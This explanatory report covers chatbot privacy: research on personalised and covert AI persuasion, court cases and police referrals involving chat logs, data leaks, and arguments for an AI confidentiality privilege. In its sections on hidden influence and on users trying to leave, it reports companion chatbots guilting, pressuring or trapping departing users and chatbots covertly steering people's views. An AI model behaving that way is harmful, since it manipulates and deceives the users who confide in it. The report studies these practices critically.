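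People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, at about the same pace. They also became more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI, whatever information the chatbot had about them. Repeated use seems to have affected both more than personalisation did.

Memory may have had two effects. The number of personal details people disclosed rose faster in the memory group, although they did not feel that they were disclosing more. In a separate task at the end, finding uses for a household object, this group also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions but no more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses that were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so they may be flukes.

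The chatbot was also meant to be helpful and had no product to sell or opinion to promote. The study therefore shows that the chatbot's memory of people's relationship troubles did not make them noticeably more receptive to ordinary advice, but it did not test what would happen if a company used the same memories to push people towards something. The researchers designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

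Akbulut and colleagues point to one reason to expect intimate information to make messages more persuasive. In a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones, and affected how much people were willing to pay. Personality is closer to what people reveal in confidence than age or political party is. But we can infer little about a months-long conversation from the effect of a tailored advert.

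### Influence that users are not told about

People who know that a chatbot is designed to persuade them can guard against it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in everyday use. They built a general chatbot and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.

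Those eight weeks moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift in another group after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The effect was small mainly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Those who did mostly saw a brief mention, and having more of these conversations did not make people change their minds more.

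Participants who used the covertly persuasive chatbot were 0.13 standard deviations more likely than those who used the ordinary one to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they trusted it no less. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could therefore lose users through covert persuasion, but these differences are small enough that a company might tolerate them.

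Chatbots could have more opportunities to influence users in intimate conversations than in political ones, because users bring up intimate subjects themselves. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband, for example, gives the chatbot a reason to discuss it at length. In a smaller experiment within the same study, researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Their views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and some of the change remained three weeks later. Advice about a marriage might have a similar effect, but this is a guess, since people may hold much firmer views about their own lives than about social media.

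### When users try to leave

Research on companion chatbots provides clearer evidence that emotional appeals can change what people do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues looked at what happens when a user says goodbye. They had GPT pose as a user on six companion apps, including Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, and say something like "I think I'll log off now" after four replies from the companion. They collected 200 responses from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

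When users said goodbye, some companion chatbots pressed them with questions or carried on as if they had not said it. Others implied that they would be hurt if the user left. The Harvard Business School AI Institute also mentions replies suggesting that the user was not free to leave, and explains that people can begin to feel responsible for a companion's supposed feelings.

These replies made real users stay longer, send more messages and write more words, and raised engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The 14-fold figure is a maximum and starts from a low base, since people who have said goodbye would otherwise write very little. But even a few more messages are useful to an app that earns money from engagement, and they give users more time to confide.

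The appeals did not depend on anyone's secrets, however. The simulated users had barely introduced themselves, and the companions' replies could have worked on almost anyone. A companion that used a particular person's fear of abandonment might be more effective, but the study did not test this, and other experiments give reason not to assume it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes two experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language or apparent personality of a chatbot that asked for charitable donations. This changed people's trust in the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but it did not consistently change how much they gave.

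### Whether people resist a system that knows too much

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, studied how people react when a system has their personal information and can pass it on. They asked 450 Americans for real information about themselves, including things they did not want colleagues or relatives to know. An AI agent then spoke for each person in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The agent had access to all of the person's information, only what they had not marked as private, or none of it.

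People whose agent had access to everything were more worried about privacy and trusted it less than the other two groups. The researchers also varied whether the agent asked for approval before every message, never asked, or asked only when it detected something sensitive. The last approach made people feel more in control and reduced both the rise in concern and the loss of trust.

The feeling of control had some basis here, because people whose agent asked for approval only at risky moments were also better at spotting leaks than people who had to approve every message. Those who approved every message may have stopped reading carefully. In the earlier experiments by Brandimarte and her colleagues, the feeling of control was a false comfort.

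These participants could see what the agent was about to tell others. Someone whose chatbot uses an old confession to choose an advert or shape its advice normally sees only the result. The experiment therefore suggests that people object to a breach of social privacy, when a system exposes their secrets to people they know. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice or object to a provider's hidden use of the same information.

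### From a secret to changed behaviour

For a private disclosure to make someone easier to manipulate, four things have to happen:

| Step | Evidence that it happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells a chatbot something intimate | Chat logs and surveys, plus experiments in which chatbots drew out more information | How often commercial chatbots are designed to encourage it |
| The system turns it into a profile | ChatGPT's saved memories, and tests in which models inferred facts people had not stated | How far providers go beyond what users wrote |
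| Someone uses the profile to choose what the person sees | OpenAI and Meta use chats to select adverts | Any sign that they use the most sensitive subjects, which both companies say they exclude |
| The person acts differently because of the profile | Small gains in political persuasion from ordinary facts | A test with intimate disclosures |

The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed models to draw personal information out of users and then work sponsored content into their replies. With GPT-4o, 13% more participants said the model had influenced them than when it showed no adverts. Because the comparison group saw no adverts, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the personal information and how much from the advertising. The figure is also based on participants' own reports of being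 influenced, not on purchases.

Nobody appears to have shown that intimate disclosures in particular make persuasion stronger. To test this directly, researchers would give the same persuasive model nothing about one group of users, ordinary facts about a second group and intimate disclosures from a third, then measure a real choice. If the disclosures added 0.1 standard deviations to the effect, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need permission to use people's secrets to influence them, and an ethics board would be right to hesitate.

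Even that test could miss what may be the most profitable use of a secret, which is knowing whom to approach and when. Salvi and Hackenburg and their colleagues assigned people a subject and measured whether personal facts improved the argument. A lender who learns that someone has missed the rent may need only an ordinary advert that arrives that evening. The average effect may also be small while a few people are badly harmed, such as a recovering gambler who describes a relapse and then sees a casino advert. The persuasion experiments provide little reassurance about either case.

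## Court cases and incidents in which private chats came out

A chat can also do harm without influencing anyone's choices, if a police officer, an opponent's lawyer or a stranger reads it. Christakis's second study, published in June 2026, describes four ways a chat can reach people outside the provider: the provider reports it to the police, the state demands it, a litigant obtains it in discovery, or a leak exposes it. Real people's chats have come out in all four ways, but nobody knows how often.

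The best available count comes from a Washington Post investigation, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), which searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. That is a minimum, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they gather. A divorce lawyer, for example, may use an embarrassing chat to get a better settlement and never file it. The 12 cases are also not a random sample, since local papers tend to report the stranger and more violent ones.

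The count gives a rough sense of scale. Even if the true number were a thousand times higher, 12,000 cases would involve only about one in 11,000 of the roughly 130 million American adults who use chatbots. The risk is much greater for someone who is getting divorced, suing an employer or under investigation.

### When the provider tells the police

OpenAI's software flags some conversations for human reviewers. If a reviewer decides that a chat shows "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company reports the user to law enforcement, according to its April 2026 blog post. A plan for next year might not count as imminent, and the wording does not cover someone who threatens only themselves. Anthropic will disclose limited information if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, according to The Washington Post's *Your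 boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, a US federal law, permits these reports when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosing the message. Christakis points out that this rule dates from an era of email and that companies now apply it to material that is more intimate and harder to interpret. Someone who types a violent sentence may be writing a story or describing an unwanted thought that horrifies them.

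According to a police affidavit, a man in Palm Beach County, Florida, repeatedly told ChatGPT, starting in March 2026, that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, and described waiting by her car after volleyball practice. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the local police. The police identified the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts since the break-up. They arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

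The charges rested on his texts to her as well as his chats, and police wrote that the chats made the threats more credible. So the report led officers to evidence outside the chatbot. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, says the report "plausibly prevented harm". That seems fair, though nobody can know what he would have done. In another case, OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Brazil who wanted to hire a hit man to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and Brazilian police arrested him.

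Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems flagged a user's account in June 2025 for possibly furthering violence, and that the company banned the account without telling the police. The user opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

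Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents for a separate investigation, and OpenAI has asked a B.C. court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

A test of imminence will tend to miss an attack eight months away. OpenAI has since said it will be more proactive about flagging conversations to the authorities. A lower threshold would flag more people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but also more people like a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the French domestic intelligence service. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and RAID, an armed police unit, arrested him on 3 April 2026.

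Police found no weapon in the home of the man arrested in Strasbourg, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to the news aggregator Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*. The prosecutor said the man had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors hospitalised him against his will after his release from custody. The report was a false alarm as a criminal lead, though it may have got a sick man into hospital, after an armed arrest over what he had typed to a US company's chatbot.

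The public hears about referrals that end in an arrest and about incidents where OpenAI made no referral and people died, so the cases above cannot show whether the company's threshold for reporting users to the police is too high or too low. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI reports, how many of those reports the police find credible, and what happens to people whom reviewers flag but do not report. OpenAI declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users it reports.

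### When police search the phone

Police often don't need the chatbot provider to get a user's chats. Many of the transcripts in the Washington Post's 12 cases came from the users' own devices. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches, generally lets a person refuse to open their phone unless police have a warrant. But "most people consent," Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the newspaper.

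Police in Springfield, Missouri, suspected a student of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park in August 2025. At about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT, in badly misspelled messages, how much trouble he was in and whether anyone could know it was him. The next month, officers woke him, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They arrested him several days later based on those messages. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years' probation.

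In the privacy calculus, the benefit the student sought was probably reassurance. A friend could have reassured him but would have become a witness. Confiding in the chatbot avoided that but left a timestamped written confession. The provider's promises about training, advertising and staff access made no difference, because the officer read the same chat history that the student could.

Investigators have used chatbot histories in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. In the prosecution over the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, the charging documents described the defendant's exchanges with ChatGPT. The chats helped the prosecution in these cases, but a chat that cleared someone would probably never reach a court or a newspaper.

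### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

When police do go to the provider, much depends on the Stored Communications Act. The Act generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents, but it allows emergency reports and sets out the legal process the government must use to obtain messages. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind and did not say whether the rules apply to conversations with a company's own software.

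Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal researcher, argues that conversations with chatbots count as electronic communications under federal privacy law. Her guest lecture from March 2026, published as *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, compares them to visits to ordinary websites. Courts have treated the exchange between a visitor's browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though no human need be at the other end. They have also treated words typed into a search box or a form as the "contents" of a communication. Pfefferkorn reasons that a chatbot prompt is also text typed and sent to a company's server, so both the prompt and the reply should count as contents. Police would then need a warrant to get them, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

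She also thinks the government agrees, because a Homeland Security agent cited the Act in his application for a warrant to OpenAI. This is weaker support, since she concedes that the agent may have reused his template for email warrants.

OpenAI lost a related argument in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. The plaintiffs had submitted the shooter's chats to a federal court in California, and OpenAI wanted them kept secret, partly on the basis of the Act. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

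The two positions conflict less than they seem to. To seal the court records, OpenAI had to give compelling reasons that outweighed the public's general right of access, and it failed to. OpenAI or another company could still prove the point with better arguments, and one district judge's ruling does not bind other district judges. Pfefferkorn's argument mainly concerns what police must do before they can read a chat, which Corley did not have to decide.

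A ruling that the Act did not cover chats would still matter a great deal to users. Courts have generally read the Act as preventing people in civil lawsuits from getting the contents of someone's messages directly from the provider. Without it, users would be protected mainly by the companies' own policies and the Constitution. OpenAI's policy is to give US law enforcement the content of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy for Grok more ambiguous, because it accepts a "subpoena, court order, or warrant", and a subpoena typically needs no judge's approval.

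Corley's order also shows that a chat can become public once it is in a court file. She set the release of the chats for 8 December and allowed redactions only for advice about explosives and other weapons. She refused the plaintiffs' request to also remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's answers to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems were central to the case. She thought a request to seal everything was especially inappropriate because *Mother Jones* magazine had already published some of the conversations. She also noted that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, but the person with the most obvious one was dead.

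Government demands to OpenAI itself are still rare but growing. Between July and December 2025 it handed over records from just over 80 accounts, more than four times the figure for the same months of 2024. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly one account in ten million. Pfefferkorn calls the number of demands "shockingly minuscule" for a company of that size. The number may be low because police can easily get the same chats from a phone, or just because few investigators had thought of asking OpenAI.

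### Searching for whoever typed the words

In a reverse search, police use a piece of information to find the person it belongs to, rather than requesting a known suspect's records. The first documented request of this kind for chatbot prompts became public in October 2025, according to heise's *Precedent*. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of a child abuse site on the dark web. He had told them he used ChatGPT and had shared two of his prompts, one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek* and the other requesting a long poem.

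The investigators used these harmless prompts to demand the account holder's name, address and payment data, along with all his other conversations. Pfefferkorn points out that the warrant sought a single account and was therefore much narrower than a reverse search. But she worries that if OpenAI can find the one account that entered a particular prompt, it can probably list everyone who entered another. Police investigating a poisoning, for instance, could request the names of everyone who had asked about a certain drug, which would include patients, worried parents and crime novelists.

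Demands of this sort can grow quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant, a demand to identify all the phones near a crime scene, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. These figures appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerns geofence warrants but is now the closest thing to guidance on chats.

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and police had no suspect. They got a warrant requiring Google to search Location History, a feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users near the building, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Chatrie argued that this was an unconstitutional search. The government replied that it was not a search because he had chosen to share the data with Google.

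That reply relies on the third-party doctrine, which the Court developed in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. Under the doctrine, someone who voluntarily gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it to the government. On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled six to three that obtaining the location data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion declined to apply the doctrine because location records reveal far more than bank records or phone numbers, and because users do not really "share" them in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see them.

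Nobody has asked the Supreme Court the same questions about chats, but its tests can be set against them:

| Test | Bank records and dialled numbers | Location History | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| How revealing is the record? | Limited | Very: it can show visits to a clinic or a private home | Very: it can contain the reason for the visit |
| Did the person share it with the company? | Yes, according to the Court | Not in the normal sense | They sent it on purpose, but to get a reply |
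| Does the person treat it as their own? | The company keeps it for its business | Yes, like a personal journal | Usually, since people reread and continue old chats |
| Is it protected from a search without a warrant? | No | Yes, with the usual exceptions | Undecided |

The government's best argument would be on the second test. A phone records its position in the background, whereas a person writes every word of a prompt and sends it to a company whose computers must process it. But people also choose to write emails and upload photographs, and Kagan listed both among the private materials that a user reasonably regards as their own even on Google's servers. She also rejected the argument that Location History was an optional extra. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) notes that the decision never mentions AI but concludes, correctly it seems, that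 the decision undercuts the claim that typing into a company's system gives up one's privacy.

Lower courts could still read the decision narrowly, as many did with the Court's previous major ruling on phone location. The justices also left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was specific enough, and a warrant for everyone who typed a certain phrase would raise the same question. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, not an opponent in a civil lawsuit or a provider that decides on its own to call the police.

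### Chats in other people's lawsuits, and in one's own

In 2023 a boy identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their apps had caused him years of addiction and mental health problems. In October 2024, when he was 14, he asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by telling him he would get a million-dollar settlement and asking what would make him happy if the money didn't. Defence lawyers put this and other intimate conversations into the public record.

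By July 2026 his lawyers had settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta, partly out of concern about putting him through a long trial. One of the lawyers, Mike Morgan, said the chats had "no bearing" on how the case ended. No court will now test that statement, and Morgan had a reason to play down the damage.

Confiding in a human professional might not have fully protected R.K.C. either. In the United States, patients who sue over harm to their mental health often have to give up some confidentiality in their therapy records, because defendants are entitled to look for other causes of the harm. But a therapist could have warned him about this. Morgan said a 15-year-old types things into a chatbot without realising that they could end up in an expert's report for the other side.

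A chat also hurt the defendant in a Michigan business lawsuit. A tyre salesman's former employer sued him, claiming that he had taken its customers to a rival. To show openness, his lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices. The search turned up a chat in which, after the lawsuit began, he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, even under a court order. In August 2026 the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees, calling his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information.

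Christakis says European courts can also obtain chats in ordinary disputes, though he bases his study mainly on US law because the leading cases are there.

### Twenty million strangers

R.K.C. and the salesman were parties to the lawsuits that exposed them, but in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to produce conversations from users who had nothing to do with the dispute. The publishers wanted to see how people used ChatGPT to create text that the publishers say infringes their copyright.

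| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The court orders OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete |
| June 2025 | Judge Sidney Stein rejects OpenAI's objection |
| 7 November 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs |
| December 2025 | Wang declines to reconsider |
| 5 January 2026 | Stein upholds the order for the whole sample |
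| Early 2026 | The demand grows to 108 million conversations |

The first of these orders, described in Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), required OpenAI to keep chats that users deleted. A chat deleted that summer would disappear from the user's app, but OpenAI kept a copy for the court. The duty to preserve new logs ended that autumn.

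Law360 (2025) dates the order to hand over the 20 million chats to a Friday in early November, but Christakis dates it to December, when Wang confirmed it. The last row of the table is based on Christakis, who does not make clear whether the 108 million include the original 20 million.

OpenAI had offered to search the sample for chats that might contain text from Times articles and to provide general data on how people used ChatGPT. The Times rejected both, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*. OpenAI argued in a filing, quoted in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, that its users had "no stake in this case and no opportunity to defend their information". It added that the news organisations were refusing to produce their own staff's chats, saying these might contain sensitive information.

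OpenAI also had a motive of its own, since the logs could help prove the case against it, but its argument about absent users does not depend on that motive. Only OpenAI represented those users in court, even though it had created the problem by storing their chats.

Stein was not persuaded. He reasoned that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI, so they had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls were secretly recorded. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists three safeguards he also relied on: the parties had cut billions of logs to a sample of 20 million, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the logs.

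The protective order is probably the strongest of the three safeguards, because lawyers who break one risk serious penalties. Removing identifying details does less, since a message like the one about the headaches would stay almost unchanged. The sample's size also offers less protection than it seems to, because people have many conversations. For example, if the lawyers drew the 20 million at random from a hypothetical total of 10 billion, each conversation would have a 1 in 500 chance of selection, but someone with 500 conversations would have about a 63% chance that at least one was in the sample.

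Stein's point about voluntary disclosure looks weaker since Chatrie, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat people as having shared private records merely because they used an ordinary service. The two cases concern different areas of law, though, and a civil judge can still order a company to produce relevant records with suitable protections.

### Asking Claude about one's own defence

After learning that he was the subject of a federal fraud investigation, the financial executive Bradley Heppner discussed possible defence strategies with Claude. Agents later seized the conversations from his devices under a search warrant. Heppner argued that privilege barred prosecutors from reading them, but Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, ruled against him in February 2026.

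The privilege between lawyer and client has three requirements, and Rakoff took them in turn:

1. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer. Claude is not a lawyer, and has none of a lawyer's professional duties.
2. The client must keep it confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect chats, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality.
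3. The client's purpose must be to get legal advice. Rakoff found this question closer. But Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Claude itself disclaims giving legal advice. If they had told him to, Rakoff suggested, Claude might have counted as the lawyers' assistant.

Heppner later gave the material to his lawyers, but that could not make it privileged, any more than giving a lawyer an old diary would. In May he was found guilty of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

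The second step matters most for people who confide in chatbots about other things, because it depends on terms that nearly every consumer chatbot shares. A different judge might have given those terms less weight, since email providers also reserve the right to disclose messages in some circumstances, and courts do not usually treat that as ending the privilege for an email to one's lawyer.

Heppner also claimed work-product protection, a separate rule that keeps the other side from obtaining material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this claim too, because Heppner had prepared the documents on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

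Other federal courts have ruled the other way. In Warner v. Gilbarco, an employment case in Michigan, the judge refused the defendants' request for records of how a woman representing herself had used AI tools. Unlike privilege, work-product protection is lost mainly when a person lets the material reach an opponent. The judge reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so typing into it disclosed nothing to an opponent. In Morgan v. V2X, a court in Colorado likewise protected the AI material of a man representing himself, but required him to name the tool he had used.

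The three decisions can partly be reconciled, because Heppner had lawyers and acted without them, while the other two were doing a lawyer's work for themselves. But the judges also disagreed about how much it matters that the chats pass through a company's system, and Christakis considers the question unsettled.

Even the more generous approach would protect few of the disclosures in this report. Work product protection covers preparation for litigation, and a person who writes to a chatbot about an affair before anyone has sought a divorce is not preparing for litigation.

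### Leaks

Some chats have been exposed by accident. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. A title such as "Coping after miscarriage" would reveal the main point of a chat. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open on the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories in plain text, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company.

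Confiding in chatbots from smaller companies may be riskier. In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that the operator of two companion apps, Chattee and GiMe Chat, had left more than 43 million messages from over 400,000 users exposed. The data contained IP addresses and device identifiers but no names or email addresses, so anyone who copied it would have had to do some work to identify the author of a message. However, a sexual or romantic conversation may well include a first name and a home town.

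In the DeepSeek and companion-app cases, researchers looking for security weaknesses found the open data. Their reports establish only that other people could have read it, and the owner of a database left open for weeks may not know whether anyone did.

Users themselves created the public links that Mollaeefar and colleagues collected. ChatGPT's sharing menu included a box that users could tick to let search engines find a conversation. Some presumably ticked it without understanding what it did. OpenAI removed the box in the summer of 2025, after journalists found personal conversations in Google results, including some about mental health. Grok had no such box. In August 2025, *Forbes* reported that pressing Grok's share button published the conversation on a page open to search engines, and that Google had indexed more than 370,000 of these conversations.

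In Nissenbaum's terms, these features silently changed the recipient of a chat from a friend to the public. They also put social privacy at risk as directly as any event in this section. A litigant or police officer has to seek out a particular person's chats, whereas a colleague or relative could come across an indexed one while searching for something else.

Many countries require companies to notify people after a breach. Christakis considers such laws necessary but thinks they come too late to address the underlying problem of how much sensitive text providers store and in what form.

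## Should chatbot conversations have legal confidentiality?

Several of the people whose chats ended up in court could have told a lawyer or therapist the same things with much less risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a few legislators want to give chatbot conversations similar legal protection. Therapist-patient privilege is the closest model for intimate conversations, and the arguments used to establish it are a good test of whether it suits chatbots.

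### The therapist's privilege

In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen, who she said was about to stab someone. She then had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. Allen's family sued Redmond and asked for Beyer's notes. A judge ordered the two women to disclose them, and when they refused he told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavourable. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

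In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 7–2 to recognize a psychotherapist-patient privilege. American courts presume that the public has a right to everyone's evidence, so a new privilege must serve an interest important enough to outweigh the loss of evidence. Justice John Paul Stevens argued that a physician can often work from an examination and test results, but a psychotherapist depends on what the patient is willing to say, and the mere possibility of disclosure might keep patients from saying it. He added that courts would lose little, because without a privilege patients would rarely make the damaging admissions that the other side hopes to find. All 50 states had already enacted some form of the privilege.

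The lower court had wanted judges in each case to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence. Stevens rejected this because patients could not then predict whether their words would be protected, and an uncertain privilege would be little better than none.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the psychotherapist privilege would cause "occasional injustice" to people who could not prove a valid claim or defence. He pointed out that people had always taken their troubles to parents, best friends and bartenders, none of whom had a privilege. He also asked how psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed if patients needed it to speak honestly.

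The privilege belongs to the patient. It covers confidential communications with a licensed psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker during diagnosis or treatment. The patient can give it up, for instance by testifying about the conversation, and may lose it by suing over her own mental health. Stevens wrote in a footnote that the privilege does not apply when only a disclosure by the therapist can prevent a serious threat of harm to the patient or someone else.

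That footnote reflects a duty that the Supreme Court of California had established 20 years earlier in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that a patient, Prosenjit Poddar, had told a university psychologist he intended to kill her. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months after confiding his plan. The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient is a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or calling the police.

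The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court accepted that predictions are difficult but considered unnecessary warnings justified by the lives saved. They may be harder to justify for a company with over a billion weekly users. The *Tarasoff* duty also does not automatically apply to a chatbot provider, because it rested on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A court would first have to find a comparable relationship between a chatbot company and its user.

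A duty to warn is also different from a duty to testify. According to the legal reference work *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, some US federal courts let a therapist testify about a dangerous patient's threats, while others hold that permission to warn a victim does not extend to testifying at trial.

#### Blocking evidence and keeping a secret

If Beyer had told Redmond's neighbours about the sessions, a privilege would not have helped Redmond, because nobody would have been trying to use the sessions as evidence. Beyer's duty of confidentiality would have forbidden this, and it also forbids a therapist to use a patient's secrets for her own benefit.

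Arizona's *Confidential relationship; privileged communications* puts both protections into one statute. It forbids a licensed behavioural health professional to divulge a client's confidences "voluntarily or involuntarily" unless the client gives up the privilege. This covers testifying in court as well as gossiping about clients or selling their information. The statute makes exceptions for clear and imminent danger to the client or others, and for reports that the law requires.

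Limits on how a company uses records and a privilege that keeps them out of court can exist without each other. HIPAA limits what a clinic can do with patients' records but allows it to disclose them under a court order. A chatbot privilege could keep a chat from a spouse's divorce lawyer but still let the provider train on it, show it to contractors and use it to choose advertisements. For the man with the headaches, a privilege would stop his wife from using the chat in court if they divorced, but not from reading it on his phone.

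### The case for an AI privilege

In June 2025, soon after the court in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, Altman wrote on X that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. He later told the podcaster Theo Von that young people especially use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and said of confidentiality for such conversations, "we haven't figured that out yet", according to Quartz.

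Altman (2025) made the argument more fully in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that society has decided it benefits when people can speak freely to doctors and lawyers, and that conversations with AI need the same level of protection because people now take the same questions to it. He proposed exceptions in which automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and human reviewers might examine threats to life, plans to harm others and risks on the scale of a massive cyberattack. If a user under 18 was considering suicide, OpenAI would try to contact their parents. That would remove the main reason the self-injuring teenagers interviewed by Ramirez and colleagues preferred the chatbot.

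OpenAI would benefit from a privilege because it would spare the company expensive fights over discovery and might keep damaging chats out of lawsuits against it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and a legislator without that interest has made it too. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona and a lawyer, told a committee that people get the best medical treatment and legal advice only if they can lay out all the facts, including things they may have done wrong. Sievers (2026), in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*, reports that Kolodin also thought a part-time legislature was poorly suited to regulating something that changes so fast, and wanted to leave the details to the courts.

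Both men rely on the idea that protection produces candour. In *Jaffee*, Stevens argued that without a privilege the revealing conversation would not take place. People already have such conversations with chatbots without a privilege, and many of the ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed had discussed their physical or mental health with it. Scalia's question about therapy before the privilege is harder to answer for chatbots than it was for therapy in 1996.

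A legal privilege for AI conversations would probably add little candour, and courts would lose existing evidence. People do hold some things back from chatbots, and nobody can count what they decide not to type. But the users researchers have interviewed seem more worried about fraud, hackers and people they know than about being sued. A privilege also cannot make people more open if they already believe that health-privacy law protects them, as some of Kwesi and colleagues' participants did.

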